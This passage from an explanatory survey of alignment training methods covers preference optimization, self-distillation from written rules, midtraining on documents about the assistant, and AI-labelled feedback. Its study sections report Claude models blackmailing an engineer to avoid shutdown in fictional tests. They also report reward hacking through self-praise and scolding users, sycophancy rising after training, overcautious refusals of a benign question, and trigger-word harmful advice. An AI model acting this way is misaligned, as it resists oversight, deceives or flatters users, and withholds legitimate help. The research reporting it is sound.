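Here, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\gamma$ is a target margin. Averaging matters because every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. Suppose the chosen answer has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and the rejected answer has 100 tokens with an average of −0.6. The rejected answer has the higher total, −60 against −100, but the chosen answer has the higher average. With $\beta$ at 2, the rewards are −1.0 for the chosen answer and −1.2 for the rejected one. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the gap of 0.2 falls short of the target, so the loss is still 0.85 even though the ranking is correct.

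Despite the shared symbol, $\beta$ in SimPO only scales the reward. It does not weight a KL penalty, because SimPO has none. Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data to keep the policy from drifting, and they measured little drift in their experiments.

Models trained with SimPO scored up to 6.4 points higher than models trained with DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers. SimPO's loss doesn't need a reward model, but Meng and colleagues used one to make some of the training pairs. For models that already followed instructions, they generated five answers to each prompt, scored them with an existing reward model and paired the best with the worst.

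The papers also disagree about which method is best, and each reports that its own generally did better than DPO. When Meng and colleagues tested these methods on a Mistral base model, SimPO scored 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2, DPO 15.1%, ORPO 14.7% and KTO 13.1%. On MT-Bench, which is also judged by a language model, all four scored between 5.4 and 6.0 out of 10. Lambert concludes that the choice among such algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data.

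### Online DPO

Online DPO uses the standard DPO loss but creates new preference pairs throughout training. At each step, the current policy generates at least two answers to each prompt in a batch, a judge picks the better one, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs. The updated policy then generates the answers for the next batch, so the training data reflect the model's current behavior.

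The drawback is that labeling must continue throughout training. A run of 1,000 steps with 64 prompts per step needs at least 64,000 new judgements, and each batch must be ready before the next step can begin. People could hardly work at that pace. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that an early version used a language model as the judge because human feedback would have been too expensive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common alternative, in which a reward model scores several answers and the highest and lowest form the pair. This requires a reward model again, but not PPO's value network.

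People can still do the labeling if training proceeds in longer rounds. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a procedure where the current policy generates pairs of responses, people or a stronger model label them, and the policy trains on all the pairs collected so far. This becomes more like ordinary DPO with occasional new data as the number of rounds decreases.

An automatic judge must also be able to reliably rank answers unlike those it learned from; otherwise, newly generated answers aren't useful. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) tested a small language model as the judge of a stronger one. The stronger model's new answers differed substantially from those in the original dataset, and the small model struggled to tell which were better.

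### Where the pairs come from now

Developers now use DPO mostly with preference pairs labeled by AI rather than people. According to Lambert, in most of the popular datasets a leading language model chooses between other models' answers. He recommends that most developers start with this approach, though he expects investment to shift back toward reinforcement learning as reasoning models make its infrastructure more reliable.

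*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that were trained with DPO after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning that relied largely on automatic checks. The reasoning model improved at each stage.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes Olmo 3's preference data. In 125,000 pairs, the chosen answer always comes from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, so these pairs need no judge. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more cover longer conversations.

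This shortcut, called delta learning, assumes that a clear difference in quality between a pair's two answers matters more than whether they resemble the policy's own. But it can teach unwanted habits, such as sycophantic agreement, which more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter version after the DPO stage. Training only on the pairs chosen by model size produced more sycophancy than training only on the pairs judged by GPT.

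The table compares what each method requires, with PPO-based RLHF in the first row. The labels can come from people or from models.

| Method | Required labels | Networks in memory during training | New answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Preference pairs, for the reward model | Policy, reference model, reward model, value network | Yes |
| DPO | Preference pairs | Policy and reference model, or only the policy with saved log-probabilities | No |
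| KTO | One good or bad label per answer | Policy and reference model | No |
| ORPO | Preference pairs whose chosen answers are worth imitating | Policy | No |
| SimPO | Preference pairs | Policy | No |
| Online DPO | New preference labels throughout training | Policy and reference model, plus any automatic judge | Yes |

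## How can a model be aligned with almost no human examples?

A pre-trained model's training text includes both careful and careless answers, so the model can often produce a good answer when given a description of one. Several methods use this ability to replace human examples. People describe how the assistant should behave, in anything from a page of principles to a long document, and a language model uses the description to generate training data.

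Most of these methods use self-distillation. The model first answers with the description in its context (the text it reads before answering). The model is then trained to answer the same way without the description.

### The four stages of SELF-ALIGN

SELF-ALIGN, from 2023, is an early and unusually complete version of the idea. Sun and colleagues applied it to LLaMA-65B, a pre-trained model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, and called the resulting assistant Dromedary. In one of their worked examples, the question is who is president of the United States in 2025. The assistant knows nothing after 2021, so to answer well it has to admit this.

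The first stage produces questions. The model reads some of the 175 human-written instructions and writes new ones. A filter discards poor or repetitive instructions, the rest join the pool, and the process repeats. For the 20 categories of difficult question, the model first suggests topics, such as water, and then writes questions that combine a topic with a category. The question about 2025 would belong to the category that requires knowledge of future events.

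In the second stage, the model produces answers. Its prompt contains 16 principles, five worked examples and the new question. Each worked example includes a passage of "internal thoughts" before the answer. In the 2025 example, the assistant uses this passage to note that the question concerns 2025 and that its knowledge ends in 2021, then picks out the principles on helpfulness, candor and dated knowledge. Based on these, it admits that it cannot predict who will be president, names the president at the time its knowledge ended and recommends checking a current source. The model imitates this pattern for the new question, choosing the relevant principles itself.

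Sun and colleagues call the third stage principle engraving. They delete the principles, worked examples and internal thoughts, then fine-tune the original model on the remaining questions and final answers. The model should now admit that its knowledge is out of date without a principle in its prompt telling it to. Removing the principles and examples from the prompt also frees more than 1,700 of the 2,048 tokens that LLaMA could read at a time. The fine-tuned model did better on alignment tests than the original model did with the principles in its prompt.

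The engraved model's answers were often too short, and it sometimes recited a passage from Wikipedia without addressing the question. The fourth stage, verbose cloning, repeats the self-distillation with a prompt that asks for thorough answers. The engraved model answered the generated questions under this prompt, and the researchers then trained the original model on the results without the prompt. In the example, the model might go from saying in one line that it doesn't know to giving some background on the election as well.

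Constitutional AI also starts from written principles, but the model uses them to criticize and revise an answer it has already written. Unlike SELF-ALIGN, it needs a model that RLHF has already made reasonably helpful. However, it can work through a long list of principles one at a time, while SELF-ALIGN has to fit them all into a single prompt.

### How well SELF-ALIGN worked

The HHH (helpful, honest and harmless) evaluation gives a model two answers to each question and counts how often it picks the better one.

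| | LLaMA-65B | Dromedary before the last stage | Final Dromedary | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Helpful | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Honest | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Other | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Overall | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Dromedary scored close to the 2023 version of ChatGPT, but LLaMA already scored 0.77 with no alignment training. Dromedary's gain over LLaMA was mostly in harmlessness, and honesty hardly changed. In this test, the models also choose between answers rather than write them, so the scores are only indirect evidence about the answers a user would see.

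The last stage lowered the overall score from 0.85 to 0.83, mainly because of the "other" category. Sun and colleagues call this loss a "verbose tax" but do not identify its cause. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers fell from 74% to 72%, but the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 57% to 61%. Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations, reached 84% on both measures.

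Sun and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge full answers. It rated Dromedary above Alpaca and one of OpenAI's InstructGPT-style models, but below ChatGPT and Vicuna. Dromedary had two example conversations in its prompt for this test. No people rated the answers, and the researchers leave human evaluation to future work. They also report that Dromedary sometimes made up information, which violated its own principles, and they warn readers not to treat the method as a reliable safeguard. They did not remove principles one at a time, so the experiment does not show which of the 16 made a difference.

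### Self-distillation from written rules

SELF-ALIGN trains on offline data, since the model writes all its answers before training, with the principles in its prompt. PolicyAlign trains on-policy, correcting the model on answers it writes without help. The "Policy" in PolicyAlign means a document of safety rules, called "the rules" below.

For general safety, Wu and colleagues took their rules from a risk-management guide published by NIST, the US standards agency, and lightly rewrote it as instructions to a model. They then gave the rules to a leading language model, such as GPT-5.4, and instructed it to write prompts requesting things the rules forbid, varying the topic, severity and wording style.

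Many of these prompts are useless for training, because the model already handles them safely. Wu and colleagues therefore have the model answer each prompt twice, once with the rules in its context and once without. Call the unaided answer $y_S$ and the guided answer $y_T$. The prompt's score is

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{|y_S|}\log\pi_\theta(y_S\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_T|}\log\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x)$$

The score is the unaided answer's average log-probability per token minus the guided answer's, both computed by the model without the rules. Suppose the unaided answer averages −0.4. If the guided answer averages −0.5, the score is 0.1, which means the model would have given a similar answer anyway. If the guided answer averages −1.6, the score is 1.2, which means the rules changed the model's behavior considerably. Training uses only the highest-scoring prompts.

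A model trained on prompts chosen by this filter resisted 87.6% of attacks in WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts that try to trick models into unsafe answers. A model trained on randomly chosen prompts with the same training budget resisted 74.1%.

Training uses two versions of the model. The student sees only the prompt, and the teacher also sees the rules, $C$. The student writes an answer, and at every token the loss compares the two versions' probabilities for what comes next:

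$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,C,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer the student has already generated, and $\pi_T$ is the teacher. RLHF uses a similar divergence to penalize the model for moving away from the reference model. In PolicyAlign, the teacher has the rules in its context, so the student can be trained just to move toward it, without a separate reward. The teacher changes slowly because its weights are a running average of the student's.

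The order of the two models in the divergence matters. It is called reverse KL when the student comes first, as here, and forward KL when the teacher does. Suppose an answer can go in three directions, and we compare two possible students with the same teacher.

| | Refuses | Offers a safe alternative | Complies | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | | |
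| Student A | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.60 | 1.29 |
| Student B | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.88 | 0.22 |

Student A almost always refuses. Student B shares the teacher's balance between refusing and offering an alternative, but complies with a fifth of harmful requests. Reverse KL gives A the lower loss because it heavily penalizes responses that the teacher almost never gives. Forward KL gives B the lower loss because it penalizes a student for neglecting responses that the teacher often gives. Wu and colleagues chose reverse KL for safety, where one unsafe answer matters more than a lack of variety.

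They trained several models and compared the results with other ways of using the same rules. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. The first column is the average rate of unsafe responses on four sets of harmful prompts. The XSTest column shows how often the model fully answered harmless questions that sound dangerous. The last column is accuracy on competition mathematics.

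| | Unsafe responses | XSTest compliance | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.5% | 94.4% | 53.4% |
| Rules in the prompt, no training | 19.3% | 85.2% | 54.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers | 8.0% | 81.6% | 40.4% |
| GRPO with a reward model that reads the rules | 7.5% | 82.0% | 52.4% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 54.2% |

PolicyAlign scored only half a point higher than GRPO on safety. Its clearer advantage is that it refused fewer harmless questions than GRPO, though still more than the original model.

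The average also combines very different failure rates. The original model gave unsafe responses less than 3% of the time on two sets of plain harmful requests, but more than 60% of the time on two sets of disguised or adversarial requests. PolicyAlign cut the latter rates to 12.4% and 15.4%, so a determined user would still get unsafe responses fairly often. Another language model classified the responses as safe or unsafe, and every test was a single text exchange.

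Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with professional codes from medicine, law and finance. On one set of financial prompts, the average harmfulness score, rated by GPT-4o from 1 to 5, fell from 4.29 to 2.21. The trained model still answered 99.3% of harmless financial questions, compared with 85.6% after supervised fine-tuning.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model with PolicyAlign took only about 10 GPU hours and no human labels. But PolicyAlign starts from models that their developers had already aligned, and it uses another company's model to generate the prompts. It adds rules to an existing assistant, whereas SELF-ALIGN tries to create one.

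### Why self-distillation can make answers shorter

A model with safety rules in its context may become safer simply by saying less, and self-distillation then makes this behavior permanent. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*) found this in models that read both images and text. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B with a written safety constitution and almost the same loss as PolicyAlign. Language models then compared its answers with the original model's on BeaverTails-V, a safety test. An unchanged model would win half the comparisons. The trained model won 64.5% on safety but only 25.0% on helpfulness.

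In one example, a user asked how trainers prepare elephants for circus performances. The original model described the techniques and explained why animal-welfare organizations consider them abusive. The trained model declined to help, condemned the practice and offered to discuss ethical alternatives.

Safety tests can easily miss this kind of damage. On VLGuard, another benchmark, the trained model complied with 96.6% of safe requests, slightly more than the original's 95.0%, even though its answers were worse. XSTest also measures compliance, so PolicyAlign's good score there does not rule out a similar loss. Wu and colleagues' other tests measured knowledge and reasoning, and those scores might not change if the model's answers became shorter or vaguer.

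Wen and colleagues first checked whether the student was copying phrases from the constitution, but found very little overlap. The cause was the teacher, whose answers became shorter, more cautious and less varied when the constitution was in its context. Reverse KL then exaggerated the change, much as it favored Student A in the table above. Adding some forward KL kept most of the helpfulness, with a win rate of 45.9%, but the safety win rate fell to 50.8%, so the training barely improved safety.

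They also offer a geometric explanation. A mathematics problem has a correct answer to move toward, but safety rules mostly mark out an area to stay away from. Their simplified model places each answer along two directions, one for expressiveness and one for how far it goes toward breaking the rules. Near the limit set by the rules,

$$\text{change in expressiveness}\;\propto\;\frac{\rho}{1-\rho^2}\times\text{distance past the limit}$$

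where $\rho$ describes how the two directions relate inside the model. If $\rho$ is zero, pushing an answer back within the limit leaves its expressiveness alone. If $\rho$ is −0.5, the push costs half a unit of expressiveness for every unit of movement toward safety. The explanation therefore holds only if $\rho$ is negative in real models.

The remedy is to train the teacher before using it. On ordinary questions, the teacher receives the constitution but learns to give the original model's answer, so that the constitution's presence alone no longer changes its style. On safety questions, it learns from answers that leading models wrote with the constitution as a guide. Language models filter these answers, and the original model rewrites them in its own style and at its usual length. Self-distillation then proceeds as before.

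The new student won 77.8% of comparisons with the original model on safety and 81.3% on helpfulness. Its accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, fell by 2.1 points, compared with 17.5 for GRPO. GRPO gave safer answers on some other tests, though it often refused safe requests. The remedy is also sensitive to its settings. Training the teacher for five passes through the data instead of two cut the student's safety win rate to 55.7%. The remedy also needs more outside material than PolicyAlign, including prompts from existing public datasets and answers from stronger models.

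Models that reason at length before answering pose another problem, because the teacher's corrections become unreliable late in a long answer. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, let a student begin an unsafe answer and then had the teacher continue it. The longer the unsafe beginning, the less often the teacher brought the answer back to safety. The usual loss still counts late corrections as much as early ones.

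The same researchers found that about 8% of tokens carried 80% of the training signal. A little over half of the signal in those tokens was unrelated to safety and came from differences in grammar and phrasing that the rules happened to cause in the teacher. So at least two-fifths of the total signal taught the student style. Their method shortens the training answers to the length at which the teacher is still reliable, and trains only on tokens that mark a turn toward caution, such as "But" or "Wait" where the student would have written "The". This uses about 2% of the tokens and halves the compute needed to generate answers. The method also uses forward KL, so researchers have not settled which direction of KL divergence works best.

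### Documents about the assistant

A developer can also use the description to generate training documents, rather than answers as in the methods so far. A language model writes thousands of articles, reports and stories in which an assistant behaves as the description says, and the developer trains the new model to predict this text, just as in pre-training. Researchers call this alignment midtraining when it happens between pre-training and fine-tuning. They hope that a model that has already learned what kind of assistant it is will need fewer examples and will behave well in situations that no example covers.

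Anthropic aligns its Claude models this way, starting from a long statement of the values and behavior it wants. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors, so even this text was not written entirely by humans.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used such documents to address a specific failure. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers attribute this to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools. Without relevant training, the model relied on what it had learned in pre-training, including from science fiction, about how an AI would behave in such a story.

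Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The first attempt to reduce this was to fine-tune it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced similar temptations and resisted them, but the rate fell only to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even less well, probably because that model was no better at recognizing good behavior in these situations.

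Next they generated new transcripts with an extra instruction in the assistant's context, such as to be open about its uncertainty and respect established rules. They removed the instruction before training, so this is again self-distillation. The assistant did the right thing in both sets of transcripts, but it explained why more often in the new set. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens of such data.

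A quite different dataset did equally well with only 3 million tokens. It consists of conversations in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice in line with the constitution. No human wrote the conversations. Claude drafted the user's request, improved it, answered it, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without this last step, the rate was 19% instead of 1%, so almost all of the benefit came from checking each answer against the constitution.

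A model probably also learns something more general from the advice data than from the transcripts of resisted temptation. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such temptations, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

Finally, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on two kinds of documents, texts about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs. None of them were about blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This was a smaller proportional drop than with the advice data, but the tests and starting rates differed. The model also learned more about the constitution from documents than from chats with the same content. In another experiment, on a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning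 on harmlessness.

### How far the documents reach

Other groups have found that the effect of documents is weaker or easier to undo. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. The clerk can either hire the cheapest crew or follow a charter, which ranks crews by rules such as who has had the fewest voyages that year. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both approaches pick the same crew.

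When following the charter conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking clerks chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after the same fine-tuning. So the documents determined which motive each model learned from examples that fit both.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk broke the charter to save money. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it could still explain the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would not have noticed the change.

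Documents were also a poor substitute for missing examples. In another version, the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, and the model could learn the other two only from the documents. It followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Some documents contained worked cases of the two clauses, and replacing these with general descriptions reduced the benefit further. Most of these results come from a single training run in one artificial setting, although in a second setting, with an invented programming language, rules left out of the examples were also learned poorly.

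Baines and colleagues also summarize two related studies from 2026. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues found that documents about a model's specification can shape how it generalizes from later fine-tuning. Cho and colleagues studied constitutional midtraining and found benefits in several settings, but weaker ones when the model had to resist pressure or conflict.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) ran a larger test. It trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents, roughly 340 million tokens, about AIs that make the right choice in a difficult situation. It trained a second copy on documents about AIs that make the wrong choice, and gave a third copy neither set. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training.

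On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the models ranked as expected. On chat tests, the two models trained on documents about AI behavior mostly scored alike, and at least as well as the third. The model trained on documents about bad behavior scored highest on one of these tests. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that the documents may have worked by making alignment a more prominent topic, regardless of what they said about it.

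These results conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic combined its documents with further training toward the same values, while OpenAI deliberately left such training out, and Baines and colleagues got good results until their examples contradicted the documents. The two companies' documents also differed, since OpenAI's contained stories about AIs in general and did not explain a particular model's constitution. The evidence fits the view that documents influence what a model learns from later examples, but have little effect when those examples are missing or contradict them.

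Training a model on documents about how AIs behave can limit the harm from bad fine-tuning examples. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 120 billion parameters on documents saying that AIs misbehave only in a special mode, marked by a made-up word. They then fine-tuned it on harmful advice with that word in its prompt. When tested without the word, the model gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not been trained on the documents. The method did not work reliably at 30 or 550 billion parameters, and an ordinary prompt that openly asked for harmful advice during fine-tuning was better at preventing harmful advice later.

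Developers can combine AI-written documents, self-distillation and reinforcement learning with an AI judge. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents from a constitution, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote questions to which the constitution's rules apply. An open-weight model answered the questions with the constitution in its context, and the researchers kept only the answers and reasoning that followed it. The model was then trained on these without the constitution in its context. Finally, it went through 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored its answers against the constitution. No person wrote or judged individual answers in these stages.

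These methods rely heavily on the wording of the description, whose effects are hard to foresee. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate models on single values to see how each affected the others. Similarity between the values' descriptions barely predicted these effects (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity in the model's internal activity as it applied each value predicted them better (0.45). A developer therefore has to train and test a model to learn what a new principle does, because reading the text closely is not enough.

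### Using the rules without training

The simplest option is to leave the model's weights unchanged and put the rules in its prompt. How well this works depends on the model. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it cut unsafe responses by about two-fifths for Qwen2.5-7B and by more than two-thirds, from 23.9% to 7.5%, for the 14-billion-parameter version. The larger model's compliance with harmless questions on XSTest also fell, from 96.4% to 82.4%. PolicyAlign did better on both measures, with 3.0% unsafe responses and 90.4% compliance.

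Two methods try to make prompting more effective. Dynamic rewarding with prompt optimization (DRPO, 2024) uses a language model to search for better instructions. The model proposes changes, scores the resulting answers on criteria it selects for each question, and keeps the changes that help most. The developer runs this search once and then places the finished prompt before every question. Reflect (2026) works on each answer separately. The model drafts an answer with a constitution in its context, rates the draft against the constitution's principles, and criticizes and rewrites it if the rating is poor.

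Neither DRPO nor Reflect needs preference pairs or training, and a developer can change the rules within minutes. Both can require more computation when the model answers, since DRPO lengthens every prompt and Reflect may generate several texts for each answer. The alignment depends on the prompt or the surrounding software, so anyone who can run the model without them gets its original behavior.

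## Can the reward model stay while the human labels go?

In RLHF with AI feedback, a language model labels the preference pairs and the rest of the training stays the same. In the best-known direct comparison, this worked about as well as using human labels. Human judgement usually still enters through a dataset that the developer reuses or through the AI judge's training.

### Constitutional AI

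For Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and the model names an app that can do it. The researchers then had the model criticize its answer using a written principle and rewrite it. In the new answer, the model describes the idea as an invasion of privacy and warns of legal trouble.

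The model revised each answer four times, following principles drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revisions, along with helpful answers to ordinary requests. Large models did about as well when told to revise an answer without criticizing it first, and their criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated.

The next stage used AI labels. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful behavior. A language model then read each pair with one of the principles and chose between answers A and B, and the probabilities it gave the two letters became the label. If it gave A 70%, the reward model learned to give A a 70% chance of being preferred, whereas a single human choice would have counted as 100%.

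Letting the judge reason before choosing made it more accurate, but also pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Policies trained on such confident labels gave more extreme answers, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

Finally, the researchers trained one reward model on both the AI labels and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as usual. People had also written 42,496 of the provocative prompts.

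Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels, at a given level of helpfulness. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using AI labels, because the goal had also changed. The older human labels rewarded evasive answers, such as a flat refusal to discuss a topic. For the new tests, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer answers in which the model explained its objections. The result does illustrate a practical advantage of AI labels, since a developer can rewrite the AI judge's instructions and relabel everything.

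The policy could also exploit this reward model. With too much training, it scolded users or added stock reassurances that they were valued and cared for. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, which seemed to help, though they did not measure the effect.

### Human and AI labels compared

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared training on human labels with training on AI labels, a comparison that Constitutional AI had left out. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They took public datasets in which people had compared pairs of answers, and had Google's PaLM 2 Large label the same kinds of pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model. Human raters judged the final answers.

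| Task | Measure | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing Reddit posts | Wins against supervised fine-tuning alone | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | Wins against supervised fine-tuning alone | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | Answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, and the two policies also tied when raters compared them directly. Both wrote longer summaries than the fine-tuned model. Adjusting for length cut their win rates to 61% and 59%, so length explains much of their gain but not their similarity to each other.

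Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67, at 2023 prices. For the AI label, they assumed that GPT-4 would process each pair twice, with about 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens each time. For the human label, they used the price of Google's labeling service, about $0.11 per 50 words. At these rates, labeling the 92,000 comparisons in the summarization dataset would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with people. Neither figure includes setup or annotator training.

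The labeling model did not have to be larger than the policy. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for the largest. Yet the policy trained on the smallest model's labels beat supervised fine-tuning 68% of the time. A reward model can average out some of the noise in individual labels.

Lee and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without training a reward model. Instead, a language model acts as the judge and rates each new answer from 1 to 10. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, and the researchers rescale it to get the reward. If the judge gives 7 and 8 a 50% chance each, the score is 7.5. Compared with training a reward model using the same small judge, this method produced summaries that raters preferred 60% of the time. One likely reason is that a general-purpose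 judge, unlike a trained reward model, does not depend on a set of old answers. But the judge must run throughout training.

### SALMON and a reward model that reads principles

In Constitutional AI, the principles influence the labels, but the trained reward model does not receive them as input, so changing its standards requires new labels and more training. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, built a reward model that receives the principles each time it scores an answer. They used an improved version of SELF-ALIGN, their earlier method, to prepare the policy for reinforcement learning.

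To produce training data for the reward model, the policy compared two of its own answers, A and B, under each of several principles. Each principle's preference score was the difference between the log-probabilities of choosing A and B. The reward model then received a random selection of principles, some of them reversed, and the label came from the principle with the strongest preference.

Suppose answer A scores 0.3 higher than answer B on concision, and B scores 1.2 higher than A on honesty. The label is B. If the honesty principle is reversed, so that it favors the dishonest answer, the label becomes A. The same pair of answers can have either label, so the reward model has to use the principles to predict the correct one.

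This let the researchers respond to reward hacking by adding principles while keeping the same reward model. During early runs, the policy learned to praise its own answers, give general advice instead of a solution, and add unnecessary lessons after solving a problem. The researchers wrote one new principle against each behavior. They describe the effect as marked but give no measurements.

The final model, Dromedary-2, scored 7.37 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.88 for Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat, which started from the same pre-trained model and used more than a million human preference labels. Dromedary-2 had already scored 6.91 before reinforcement learning. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the researchers left human evaluation to future work.

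Sun and colleagues report that Dromedary-2 needed six worked examples, 31 principles and no preference annotations. They collected no new human preferences, but they first trained its reward model on 160,000 existing ones from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, partly to prevent reward hacking. SALMON shows that a developer can reuse old human labels with a new model and steer the result with principles, but it does not show that the reward model would work as well without those labels.

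### Self-rewarding models

The model being trained can also be the judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging answers. To make the judging examples, they had a model write reasons and scores for answers that people had already ranked, and kept only the judgments whose scores matched the human ranking.

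The trained model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair for DPO. The first round produced 3,964 pairs. The updated model produced another 6,942, and the researchers trained it on those as well. This loop needs no separate reward model, but it still depends on a reward signal, which now changes along with the policy.

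| | After initial fine-tuning | After one DPO round | After two DPO rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of answers, relative to the start | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

In the second row, the model appears to have become a better judge without any new human data, though only by three points. The 1,630 judging examples had made a much bigger difference, since a model trained without them agreed with the human rankings only 65.1% of the time. Most of the judge's measured improvement over ordinary fine-tuning therefore came from human rankings.

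The growing length of the answers makes the win rates harder to interpret, because GPT-4 was the judge and language models tend to favor longer answers. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found the same trend. The model improved little at mathematics and reasoning, and the team did not test its safety. The new prompts came from Llama 2-Chat, which was aligned with RLHF, so they are another indirect source of human feedback.

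*ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) removed that outside model and extended the process to ten rounds. It used 5,000 instruction examples and 4,000 human ratings of answers to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and its judge. In each round, the judge picked the best of 200 answers to each prompt for further fine-tuning. The final model averaged 8.22 when graded by GPT-4o, compared with 8.25 for Meta's own aligned version, which used millions of human annotations. Yasunaga and colleagues still consider good human seed data essential and conclude that human input cannot be eliminated entirely.

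### PARED and rewards from demonstrations

According to Lambert, developers now use AI judges to test models and to score answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a task, as well as to label preferences. Scoring with rubrics extends reinforcement learning to questions whose answers a program cannot check.

A developer can also derive a reward from examples of good answers, with no one comparing pairs. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, because it works backward from good behavior to a reward that would explain it. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, applied it in a method called PARED. They describe each answer with eight numbers, which cover helpfulness, harmlessness, length and the mix of topics. A simple classifier then learns to tell the demonstrations from the policy's own answers, and the reward is

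$$r(x,y)=\log D\big(\phi(x,y)\big)$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of eight numbers and $D$ is the classifier's estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration. An answer with a probability of 0.2 gets a reward of −1.61, and one with 0.8 gets −0.22. As the policy improves, the researchers retrain the classifier on its latest answers.

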